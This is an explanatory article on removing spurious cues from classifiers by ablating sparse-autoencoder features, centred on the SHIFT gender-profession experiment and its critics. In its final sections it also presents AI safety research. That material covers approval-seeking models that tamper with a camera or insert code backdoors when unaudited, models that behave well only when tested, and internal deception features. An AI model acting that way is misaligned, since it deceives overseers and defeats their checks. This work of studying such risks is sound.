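# Debiasing by feature ablation as a model of removing unwanted cognition from AI systems

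## Spurious cues, internal features and ablation

Debiasing by feature ablation changes what a trained neural network relies on to make a decision. Researchers break the network's internal activity into components that a person can often recognise, identify the ones that should not affect the decision, and hold those at zero while the network runs. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used this method to remove a gender cue from a classifier that sorted biographies by profession. Some researchers see that result as a small working model of the much harder task of finding and disabling unwanted cognition in advanced AI systems. This means internal computation that the developers would reject if they understood it, such as pursuing an unintended goal or reasoning about how to mislead.

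### A classifier on top of a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, with hundreds of entries in a small model and thousands in a large one. Each list can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per entry, and much of what follows concerns directions in that space. Nobody assigns meanings to the entries, but once a model has learned to predict text, they contain a good deal of information about the text that other programs can use.

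The cheapest way to get a classifier out of a language model is to leave the model alone and train a linear probe on its activations. The probe multiplies each entry of the activation vector x by a learned weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = w · x + c

The sign of the score determines the class, and a standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns the score into a probability. Marks and colleagues built their classifier this way on Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They averaged the activations of its second-to-last layer over all the tokens of a text and fitted the probe to those averages, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The probe can use anything that x contains, because nothing in its training confines it to the property the designers intended.

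Researchers also use probes to test whether a model contains certain information at all. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that an ordinary probe can only identify what someone could decode from the activations. To show that the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene on it and see the output change.

### The hospital in the X-ray

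A spurious cue is a property of the input that predicts the training labels but that the classifier is not meant to use. Suppose a team wants to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and all its pneumonia images come from hospital A and all its healthy ones from hospital B. A classifier could fit the labels by using signs of disease in the lungs or by using whatever distinguishes the two hospitals' images. Either rule would score perfectly on the training data and on any test images from the same collection.

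A milder version of this happened with real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained image-recognition networks on X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient ranks above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from them, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. It also did worse within each of the two original hospitals, at 0.805 and 0.733, as one would expect if it relied partly on telling the hospitals apart.

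The most persuasive part of the study is an experiment in which Zech and colleagues controlled the strength of the cue. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia in the training sets the same and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. A stronger cue raised the network's score on new images from those hospitals but lowered it on images from Indiana. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on new images from the pair and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the other hospital, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641.

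Cropping the images would not have removed the cue either. A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the images from the two training sites. It detected the metal tokens that technicians place in a corner of the picture, but most other regions of the image also indicated the hospital. The team noticed some of the differences, such as an inverted colour scheme on the emergency department's scanners, only when they went through images by hand. The problem recurred in the later study *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, where models lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals.

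A network may learn the hospital rule even when the medical one fits too, partly because of simplicity bias. Where several cues predict the label, networks tend to settle on the one that is easiest to fit, as Delzer and Bender (2026) explain in their comparison of remedies, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. A scanner's colour scheme is easier to fit than a faint shadow on a lung. The images held back for testing usually share the cue, so the problem does not show up in ordinary accuracy figures.

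### Why the usual remedies need more labels

The obvious fix is to collect pneumonia images from hospital B and healthy ones from hospital A. These would supply disambiguating labels, which are labelled examples on which the intended and unintended rules give different answers. Most standard remedies try to make better use of a small number of such examples.

The best-known method is group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019) describe in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. It divides the training data into groups fixed in advance and minimises the loss on whichever group is doing worst. Combined with strong regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, it raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points across three tasks. For the X-rays, the groups would be the four combinations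 of diagnosis and hospital. When all the pneumonia cases come from hospital A and all the other cases come from the other hospital, two of the four groups are empty, so there is no loss on them to minimise. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the final layer, on a small set with equal numbers from every group, so it needs the same missing images. Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels. It trains one model, then trains again with extra weight on the examples the first model got wrong. But if the cue is never wrong, the first model's mistakes do not reveal it.

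Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, tested this extreme case. Each input paired a handwritten digit with a photograph. In training, zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, and the classifier was meant to use the photograph. On test data that mixed the pairs freely, ordinary training, Group DRO and Just Train Twice all did no better than random guessing (50%). Lee, Yao and Finn's method trains two classifiers that are both accurate on the training data, and pushes them to disagree on unlabelled images in which digit and photograph vary independently. One label on a disputed image was then enough to choose between them. They give the example of a classifier that has seen only cows on grass and camels on sand, where one labelled image of a cow in the desert shows whether to classify by animal or background.

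Very little information is missing, then, but it can be hard to get. Delzer and Bender found that needing group labels still hinders many methods in practice, because annotating by hand is often infeasible and the automated tool they tried worked poorly when the minority groups were very small.

Lee and colleagues also noted a way to choose between the two classifiers without new labels. They made heat maps showing which part of one ordinary training image each classifier used. One used the digit and the other used the photograph, so a person who knows the purpose of the task can pick the right one by looking at the maps. This requires information about how the classifiers reach their answers instead of information about which answers are right. Heat maps help when the cue and the signal occupy different places, but in the hospital X-rays the cue was nearly everywhere. Separating a cue and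 a signal that overlap in the input requires looking at how the network represents them.

### Sparse autoencoders

A concept usually can't be matched to an individual neuron, a single entry in the network's activations, because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network represents concepts as directions in the space of activations and fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles. This works if only a few concepts are present at any one time.

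A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second, smaller network that tries to recover those directions. Its training uses no labels, only a large stock of activations from the model under study. For each activation vector x it produces the decomposition

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction of length one, and the full set of them is the SAE's dictionary. The entries are called features (or "latents" in some papers). The number fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active on this input, and for most features it is zero. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every input. The last term, ε(x), is the error, the part of x that the dictionary failed to reproduce. Training penalises both the size of the error and the total activity of the features, and the second penalty keeps the sum to a few terms.

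The dictionary in Marks and colleagues' SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations had dimensions. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. An SAE does not come with names for its features, so a person or another language model reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a description. Some features represent something quite specific, like the Golden Gate Bridge, and others something abstract, like errors in computer code.

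The decomposition is only approximate. The error term accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance in the activations that Marks and colleagues studied, and for as much as 35% in Claude 3 Sonnet. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, add that the dictionary often lacks the concept someone wants. For example, SAEs trained on general text usually lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one. Anything in the error term, or spread over many features, is hard to find by reading features one at a time.

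### Ablation, steering and attribution

With the activations in this form, we can change one term and leave the rest alone. In an invented example, a probe scores written X-ray reports, and a positive score means pneumonia. The SAE works on the same activations as the probe. One report describes a healthy patient at hospital A and activates three features. A feature's "push", w · vᵢ, is how much one unit of that feature adds to the score.

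| Feature (invented) | Activity fᵢ | Push per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow on the lung | 0.5 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| Hospital A's report template | 2.0 | +1.5 | +3.0 |
| "Lungs are clear" | 1.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Everything else (b, ε and c) | | | −0.5 |

The score is 1.5, which the formula above converts to an 82% probability of pneumonia. The diagnosis is wrong because of the template.

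Ablation means holding a feature at zero, or at its average value, while the model runs. With the template feature at zero, the score drops by 3.0, to −1.5, and the probability of pneumonia drops to 18%. If the feature's average over all the training reports is 0.8, holding it there gives a score of −0.3 and a probability of 43%. Either way, the template no longer causes scores to differ between reports. The method depends on correctly identifying the irrelevant feature. Someone who mistook "lungs are clear" for the irrelevant feature and zeroed it instead would raise the probability of pneumonia to 97%.

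Steering means adding or subtracting a direction in the activations to strengthen or weaken what it represents. Subtracting one unit of the template direction lowers the score from 1.5 to 0. Steering has the same effect on every input, so the score of a report from hospital B, where the template feature is inactive, would also drop by 1.5 points. Ablating the feature to zero would leave that report's score unchanged.

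Attribution estimates how much each feature contributes to a given output, and researchers use it to decide which features to read. Marks and colleagues define the contribution as the change in the output when the feature is set to zero, which for the template is −3.0. Measuring this one by one for many thousands of features would take too long, so they multiply the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as the feature changes, by the change needed to bring the feature to zero. Here that gives 1.5 × (−2.0) = −3.0, which is exact because the probe is linear. When there are further layers between the feature and the output, the estimate can be wrong, and in Pythia-70M it was too low in the earliest layers. Averaging the gradient over ten points on the way to zero made the estimate considerably more accurate but took more computation.

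### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The alignment worry resembles the X-ray problem. Developers train language models partly by rewarding answers that human overseers approve of. Marks and colleagues point to a concern that in some of this training "overseer approval" and "desirable behavior" predict the reward equally well. A model that learned to seek approval would then earn the same rewards as one that learned to behave well, just as the hospital rule scored as well as the medical one. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that a model with a high alignment score may have learned either a shallow policy that fails in new conditions or to recognise when someone is testing it.

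Disambiguating labels are harder to get here than in medicine. Someone would have to find situations in which the two models act differently, then recognise which model acted well. The first step is impossible if the models are behaviourally identical, meaning that they give the same outputs on every input available for testing. There is also no dataset that labels each answer with the reasoning that produced it.

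Templeton and colleagues found features inside Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and changing those features changed the model's output. They also warned against concluding much from the existence of such features alone, since a model can have a feature that represents lying without itself producing lies.

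## How gender was removed from a profession classifier without labels

Marks and colleagues' method, Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT), doesn't need disambiguating labels. They list the features a classifier relies on, judge whether each is relevant to the task, and ablate those that aren't. If the ablation damages the classifier, they can retrain it on the original data.

### Male professors and female nurses

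The data come from Bias in Bios, a public collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. Marks and colleagues kept only the professors and nurses and drew two sets from them. The ambiguous set contains male professors, labelled 0, and female nurses, labelled 1, so a classifier can fit the labels by learning profession, gender, or a mix of the two. The balanced set, kept for testing, contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

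Their classifier was a linear probe on Pythia-70M, and they trained it only on the ambiguous set. On the balanced set it got the profession right 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, reading 0 as "male" and 1 as "female". Because the four groups are equally large, these two figures are enough to work out where the mistakes were. Let a be the classifier's accuracy on male professors and female nurses, the kinds of people it saw in training, and let b be its accuracy on female professors and male nurses. For the people in b, a wrong answer about profession is a right answer about gender, so

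profession accuracy = (a + b) / 2

gender match = (a + 1 − b) / 2

Solving these equations gives 99.3% for a and 24.5% for b, so when profession and gender conflicted, the classifier's prediction matched gender about three times in four. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups, was 24.4%.

### Finding the features that matter

To find out what produced this behaviour, the team used SAEs at 16 points in the model. One covered the embedding, the step at which each token first becomes a list of numbers, and there were three more in each of the five layers up to the probe. Together these dictionaries hold about half a million features. For each feature, the team wanted to know how much the classifier's loss would change with that feature at zero. The loss is

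m = −log C(y|x)

where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label y for biography x. It is close to zero when the classifier is confident and right. The effect of a feature with activity a is then

effect = m(x, with a set to 0) − m(x)

A large positive effect means that the classifier does worse without the feature. Marks and colleagues estimated the effects with their ten-point average of gradients, a technique called integrated gradients:

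effect ≈ (0 − a) × (1/10) × Σ_α ∂m/∂a, with the gradient at αa, for α = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9

The sum covers ten values of the feature, from zero to just below its actual activity.

The healthy patient in the invented X-ray example shows why the averaging helps. A single gradient gave the exact change in that patient's score, but it only approximates the change in loss, because the loss is a curved function of the score. The classifier gave the patient an 18% chance of being healthy. Ablating the template feature reduces the loss from 1.70 to 0.20, a true effect of −1.50. The gradient at the starting point gives an estimate of −2.45, while the average over ten points gives −1.40.

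The team added up each feature's effects over all the tokens in a biography, averaged the totals over many biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average effect was larger than 0.1 in either direction.

### Reading 67 features

Next, the researchers interpreted each feature by looking at the passages that activated it most strongly and the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they ablated it. The passages came from the Pile, a large collection of general text, so this step used no labels and no extra biographies.

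Many of the 67 features the classifier depended on detected gendered pronouns or names. One was active on female-related words in biographies of women, and it made words like "husband" and "née" more likely to come next. The team marked it as irrelevant to profession. They kept one feature that was active on words like "RN" and "nurse" and another that was active on passages about science and academia. In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

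The researchers held those 55 features at zero and tested the classifier again. They then took the optional last step of retraining the probe, without changing the language model. They retrained it on the ambiguous set, where gender still predicted every label, so the new probe could have relearned the old rule if the ablation had left an easily usable trace of gender in the activations.

### What the ablation achieved

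The table shows the results on the balanced set for Pythia-70M and for Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters that the team added in a later version of the paper. All figures are percentages. A classifier that ignores gender would have a gender match of 50%.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender match | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender match | Gemma: worst group |
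|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
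| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Oracle (trained on the balanced set) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

A convenient way to read these numbers comes from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. They express the gain from ablation as a share of the largest gain one could hope for:

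S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

Here A_base is the accuracy of the original classifier, A_abl its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle the accuracy of a classifier trained on the right labels. For profession accuracy on Pythia-70M, ablation alone scores (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or about 0.86, and ablation with retraining scores 1.0. The scores for the worst group are a little lower, at 0.76 with ablation alone and 0.96 after retraining.

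The comparison with neurons supports the choice of SAE features. Marks and colleagues first tried to run SHIFT on individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. They had also asked machine learning researchers to rate the interpretability of components from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on this task averaged 81.5, and the 30 most influential neurons averaged 36.0. The team therefore gave neuron ablation an unfair advantage by using the balanced set to find the 55 neurons most responsible for gender-based answers. Ablating these neurons still recovered less than half of the possible gain on Pythia. The neurons most involved in gender were also useful for recognising professions.

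To check the human judgement, the team also used balanced labels to find the 55 features that did most to make the classifier's answers follow gender, and ablated those instead. This gave the same profession accuracy as the human selection and a lower worst-group accuracy, so on Pythia, choosing features without the labels did not reduce either accuracy.

Concept bottleneck probing is the only other method in the table that works with the same data as SHIFT. The team picked 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "patient", "triage", "tenure" and "dissertation", and measured how similar each biography's activations were to the model's activations for each keyword. They then trained a probe on those 20 similarities alone. On Pythia, this recovered about 69% of the possible gain.

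On Gemma, ablation without retraining did much worse. The team found 46 features there and judged 43 of them irrelevant. Zeroing those 43 nearly eliminated the reliance on gender but raised profession accuracy only to 76.0%, a score of 0.30. Average accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose to 74.5%, yet accuracy on the worst group was 50.0%. By the equations above, the worst group must have been one of these two, and accuracy on the other must have been about 99%. The ablated classifier was therefore labeling far too many people as nurses or far too many as professors, probably because removing 43 features shifts the total score, so the old probe's cut-off between the two classes no longer fits. Retraining can correct that, and it raised Gemma's profession accuracy to the oracle's level without restoring the reliance on gender.

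### Deleting a few words does as well

Critics of the experiment argued that the task is too simple to show much about SHIFT. The probe averages its input over all the tokens in a biography, so word order and context hardly matter. Gender appears mostly in a few very common words, and professions have distinctive vocabularies, so a method could succeed just by ignoring words like "she".

Some of the evidence comes from ablating features only at the embedding, where the model has not yet combined a token with anything around it, so a feature can only track particular tokens. Karvonen and colleagues found that ablating gender features there raised accuracy on the professor and nurse task from 59% to 86%, compared with 88% for ablating them at every location. The critics repeated this with the original 55 features, ten of which are embedding features. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6% accuracy,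 with 72.3% on the worst group. This was better than ablating the other 45, which the SAEs had found in later layers and which gave 84% and 58.5%.

The critics then dropped the SAEs. They deleted pronouns, possessive pronouns and gendered titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies and trained an ordinary linear probe on the ambiguous set. With activations from layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the probe reached 93.7% on the balanced set and 89.2% on the worst group, compared with 93.1% and 89.0% for SHIFT with retraining. The task barely requires a language model, since a probe on only the embeddings of one other model reached 92.7% after the deletions.

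Two other results make the comparison a little less one-sided. When the critics trained the probe on layer 4, as Marks and colleagues did, word deletion gave only 86.5%, well short of SHIFT with retraining. Ablating the 45 later features gave 84%, which shows that ablation can remove most of the bias without changing the embedding. But those features may be active on the same few words, through information passed on from earlier layers, so the experiment can't show whether the method removes the concept of gender or just a list of words.

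### Working as intended and beating the alternatives

SHIFT's first author, Samuel Marks, agreed with the main criticism, that a simpler method can match SHIFT on this task given the same resources. He replied that showing a method works as intended is different from showing that it outperforms other methods. The experiment still shows that SHIFT works as intended, since it could have failed, for example if the ablations had left enough information about gender for the classifier to relearn the same rule. But SHIFT doesn't outperform simpler techniques here, because word deletion works as well, and Marks thinks people often underrate how much it matters to outperform them.

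SHIFT may have succeeded only because ablating gender features amounts to deleting gendered words, in which case it would fail wherever word deletion fails. A defender of SHIFT might answer that word deletion just happens to suit this dataset, and that there seems to be no reason why SHIFT should fail on other tasks where word deletion would. Marks is not convinced by the second claim. He says he will worry that SHIFT is "fancy token deletion" until someone finds a task where it works and deleting tokens doesn't.

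His worry has a precedent in saliency maps, a kind of heat map for image classifiers. They looked convincing until researchers made them for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and got maps that looked just as good. The technique was apparently doing little more than finding edges. Marks proposes testing interpretability methods on practical problems against the best alternative method that has access to the same data, which he calls a fair fight. Without that restriction, he is sure SHIFT would lose to training on biographies collected or generated to separate gender from profession.

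Marks considers the results that don't involve embedding features "very weak evidence" that SHIFT would work more generally. These are the 84% on Pythia and the results on Gemma, for which the team used no SAE at the embedding.

He also points to an advantage over word deletion, which requires someone to know already that gender is the problem. A person reading a list of influential features could discover a cue that nobody had suspected, which would be valuable in cases like the hospital X-rays. The gender experiment didn't test this, because the people judging the features had built the dataset and knew what they would find. A blind version would give the features to someone who knew only that the classifier was supposed to recognise professions. Even then, biographies would be an easy case, because a plain word-counting classifier trained on the ambiguous set would presumably give large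 weights to "he" and "she", and anyone who looked at the weights would see the problem.

### Automated versions

Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of SAE quality, on the reasoning that a better dictionary should allow a cleaner removal. They replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated from 0 to 4 how strongly each feature related to a concept and agreed only moderately with human labels. They ranked features with a simpler form of attribution:

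I = (d · P) × (mean activity on one class − mean activity on the other)

Here d is the feature's direction and P is the probe's weight vector. The second factor discounts features that are equally active on both classes. For instance, a feature for full stops might strongly affect the score, but it would affect both classes in the same way.

The 16 SAEs in the original experiment turned out to be unnecessary. A single SAE of a newer type called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features, gave 90% accuracy on Pythia at layer 4. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) also found that the choice of SAE made a large difference. Its SAEs, which were specialised for rare concepts, reached 90.2% on the same task and 88.5% on the worst group, without retraining. However, the researchers used the balanced set to choose the features for that result. The result therefore shows that a better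 SAE can separate gender from profession more cleanly, but not whether a person without labels would have picked the same features.

Karvonen and colleagues trained classifiers on Gemma-2-2B using data in which gender and profession always agreed, and the classifiers unexpectedly learned mostly profession. For professors and nurses, accuracy on the balanced data was 86% for profession and 64% for gender. Because there was little gender bias to remove, they ablated features for profession instead. Gender accuracy rose to 83% and profession accuracy fell to 65%. This is a reasonable way to test whether an SAE separates two concepts, but it does not correct a fault in the classifier.

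The Gemma classifier's reliance on gender also depended on its training settings. With large training batches, its gender accuracy was below 55%. Marks and colleagues trained a Gemma classifier that followed gender 82% of the time, but only after using the balanced set to find the layer at which the classifier generalised worst. They disclosed this choice, which they made to leave the most room for improvement. The Gemma result therefore describes a bias they searched for, while the Pythia classifier became biased at a layer they chose without using the balanced set.

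Karvonen and colleagues also built a test on Amazon reviews, where the two properties are the product category and whether the reviewer liked the product. Marks has suggested that this test could be used to compare SHIFT with word deletion. Opinions aren't expressed through a short list of words like the pronouns and titles that indicate gender, and a word like "cheap" can be praise or a complaint. But the team was comparing SAEs with one another and did not try word deletion.

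Their other test, targeted probe perturbation, doesn't need a spurious cue, so it can be used on almost any labelled text. It uses texts from several classes and a separate probe for each class. The researchers ablate the features that matter most to one probe and measure how much accuracy every probe loses. In a hypothetical example, ablating the features for "dentist" might lower the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 60% while the probes for other professions lose two points. That gap would indicate that the SAE had isolated the concept. The test doesn't measure whether a person could spot an unwanted feature.

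A high score doesn't prove that the features are meaningful either. Without the language-model judge, an SAE with random weights did relatively well on targeted probe perturbation. The team thinks this is because about 9,000 of its features were active at once, several times the number of dimensions in the activations. Saliency maps failed in a similar way.

### Faster attribution on larger models

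A more recent method speeds up the search for features. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, introduce CircuitLasso, which replaces the gradient calculations with a regression. They record the features' activities on the training biographies and look for weights A that predict the labels while keeping the weights few and small:

minimise prediction loss(y, A · z) + λ Σ |Aᵢ|

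The vector z holds the feature activities, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for using more features. The penalty drives most weights to zero or close to it, and a person examines the features with the largest remaining weights. The researchers then set the gender-related ones to zero and can also retrain the classifier. Because the classifier works directly on the features, they don't have to convert the edited features back into activations.

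Yin and colleagues compared this with their own runs of SHIFT and included Gemma-2-9B, which is over a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. The table gives accuracy on profession, then accuracy on the worst group, both in percent. The times exclude the hours people spent reading features.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 67.7 | 90.1 / 86.8 | 94.7 / 91.5 |
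| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 72.8 / 43.7 | 77.1 / 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 89.0 | 94.2 / 92.4 | 96.0 / 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 94.2 / 88.7 | 95.1 / 92.9 | 96.9 / 91.5 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 91.4 | 95.1 / 91.7 | 95.7 / 90.5 |
| Time for SHIFT, no retraining | 258 s | 371 s | 908 s |
| Time for CircuitLasso, no retraining | 37 s | 47 s | 107 s |

CircuitLasso was seven to eight times as fast and about as accurate. Yin and colleagues present the speed as their contribution and the small gains in accuracy as a side benefit. The results also show that SHIFT still works on a much larger model, Gemma-2-9B, if the classifier is retrained after ablation. Ablation alone left accuracy for the worst group at 67.9%.

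On Pythia, SHIFT with retraining beat the 20-keyword baseline by about 10 points on profession accuracy and 21 on worst-group accuracy. On Gemma-2-9B, its lead on profession accuracy was only 1.3 points, and the keyword method did slightly better on the worst group. Simple methods that use a language model's activations seem to improve as the models do, and on this task they have nearly caught up with SHIFT. The keyword method requires only words that describe the intended task, so nobody has to know about the gender cue. Those words are easy to list for nursing but might be much harder to list for something like honesty.

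Yin and colleagues also used Bias in Bios and did not include word deletion as a baseline. Researchers still seem not to have shown a task where word deletion fails and SHIFT succeeds. A good candidate would have a cue that depends more on context than on vocabulary. The critics propose trying to separate correctness from flattery inside reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during training. An answer that begins "You're right" may be correct or flattering, depending on whether the user was right, so deleting the phrase would not separate the two.

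## The argument from biased classifiers to misaligned models

*Discriminating Behaviorally Identical Classifiers* (Marks, 2024), published soon after the SHIFT paper, explains how a classifier that sorts nurses from professors relates to a very different case, an AI system with a hidden goal. Marks starts with an argument that, if sound, would show that AI systems are safe by default. Developers train models to get high scores, so if only well-behaved models could get the highest scores, training would produce well-behaved models.

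Bad models can earn human approval too. In one of Marks's examples, a model guards a diamond in a vault, and its overseers check whether the diamond still appears on a camera. The model could pass this check by tampering with the camera after a theft. In another, a model writes secure code when a close audit is likely and inserts subtle backdoors the rest of the time. Marks did not claim that either had happened, but he estimated a 5–10% chance that approval-seeking models would cause an existential catastrophe.

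Overseers normally try to get good and bad models to produce different outputs, and then work out which output is better. They can have models debate each other's answers, or ask a model for steps that a person can check. Marks pessimistically assumes that none of this works, because nobody can distinguish the models by what they do. Overseers would then have to judge a model by whether it performs the intended internal computation, which he calls cognition-based oversight.

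### Two classifiers with the same answers

For chatbots this assumption is hard to state exactly. Two chatbots rarely produce the same text, so the assumption is really about how well people can judge the differences. Marks therefore turns to classifiers, whose answers can match exactly. Let D be everything the classifier is supposed to handle, and let A be the ambiguous part of D, the only part for which developers have labels. Two classifiers are behaviourally identical on A if

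C₁(x) = C₂(x) for all x in A

Suppose C₁ follows the intended rule and is more accurate over all of D. Developers must work out which classifier is C₁. They may use samples from A and look at the classifiers' internal activations, but they have no labelled example on which the two classifiers disagree.

Ordinary testing cannot identify the right classifier, because both give the same answers on A. If they arrive in random order, a procedure that uses only those answers will pick the right one half the time. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of how much the choice matters. If A makes up a share p of D, the overall accuracies can differ by at most 1 − p. When p is 99.9%, that is a tenth of a percentage point, but the remaining 0.1% of cases might include every one where a thief has the diamond and the camera shows it in place.

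Marks proposes finding and reading the influential features, as in SHIFT, and preferring the classifier with fewer features that look wrong for the task. The gender experiment was slightly different because it had one biased classifier and no good one to compare it with. Marks expects this made the task harder. He also treats the ablation as a bonus, because the problem as he defines it was solved once the researchers saw that most of the influential features were about gender.

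### Missing labels and missing inputs

In the hard version of the problem, developers have no inputs on which the classifiers disagree. In the relaxed version, they have such inputs but don't know the right answers, so they can study what happens inside each classifier on those inputs. Lee, Yao and Finn's method addresses the relaxed version, because it needs unlabelled images on which its two classifiers can disagree. Marks presents SHIFT as a solution to a simple case of the hard version. He prefers progress on the hard version because he doubts that developers will always have many disputed inputs.

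The table sets the gender case beside three alignment problems with the same form.

| Case | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Where the rules agree | Where they differ | What developers lack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Profession | Gender | Male professors, female nurses | Female professors, male nurses | Inputs and labels, by design |
| Factual claims | "True" | "Looks true to humans" | Claims people can check | Claims too hard for people to check | Labels |
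| Diamond vault | "All is fine" | "The sensors look fine" | Accurate sensors | Sensors someone has tampered with | Labels, and possibly inputs |
| Deployed model | "Behaves" | "Behaves while tested" | Tests | Real use that tests fail to imitate | Inputs |

When the problem involves factual claims, researchers call it "eliciting latent knowledge". People can confirm that Paris is the capital of France, but they may be unable to confirm that no input will make a complicated program misbehave. A model more capable than any human might know the answer, and developers want a classifier that reports it instead of predicting what a clever person would conclude. The vault is a case of measurement tampering, for which Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has built a benchmark with four datasets. Each dataset has a trusted portion with accurate measurements and further unlabelled inputs whose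 measurements may be wrong, so the benchmark tests the relaxed version.

There is already some evidence of the problem in deployed models. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn describes how this complicates the obvious remedy of training against bad behaviour. After that training, a model might be truthful, or truthful only because it is being tested, and the two can look the same from outside.

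These problems are hard for different reasons. Factual claims that nobody can check are easy to write down but hard to label. With the code-writing model, an auditor might well recognise a backdoor but can't create a convincing situation in which the model would insert one. Neither difficulty exists for biographies, because male nurses are easy to find and their profession is easy to confirm. The researchers deliberately withheld that information, which let them measure success afterwards. The experiment therefore reproduces the missing information in the alignment cases, but not the reasons it is hard to get.

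Debiasing experiments also separate different concepts from the ones that matter for safety. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes*, which matched SHIFT by deleting words, argues that researchers have concentrated on how well a method separates concepts and have thought too little about which concepts to separate. Past studies have tried to separate gender from profession, or a review's sentiment from the type of product. Safety would require separating "doing what the human wants" from "doing what looks good to the human", and the paper suggests that methods are good enough to start testing on pairs like that.

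### Does general text give the answer away?

One reader of Marks's post doubted that the gender experiment was an instance of the hard version. The SAEs learned their features from the Pile, and the researchers interpreted the features partly by reading passages from it. A collection of general text that large presumably mentions many female professors and male nurses. The method therefore drew on unlabelled passages that break the correlation between gender and profession, which would place the experiment closer to the relaxed version.

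Marks replied that the researchers could have interpreted the features about as well from the ambiguous biographies alone. If a feature is active only on female pronouns, a reader would notice that there too. Biographies of female nurses could not rule out that a feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considers that hypothesis a little crazy. He accepts that such hypotheses could be harder to dismiss with larger models and subtler behaviour, but he sees no fundamental reason why the method would need disambiguating inputs.

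Repeating the interpretation step with only the ambiguous biographies would test this prediction. It seems likely to be right about pronouns, but it covers only how people read the features and doesn't explain how the features came to be separate. Before anyone trained a classifier on it, Pythia-70M had learned from the Pile, where gender and profession vary independently in a great deal of text. The classifier then mixed two concepts that the language model represented separately, and SHIFT could separate them again. The same might hold for a misaligned model if its bad behaviour draws on concepts that are common in ordinary writing, such as lying to avoid punishment. There is less reason to expect it for a distinction that is rare in ordinary writing.

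### Problems that behaviour cannot reveal

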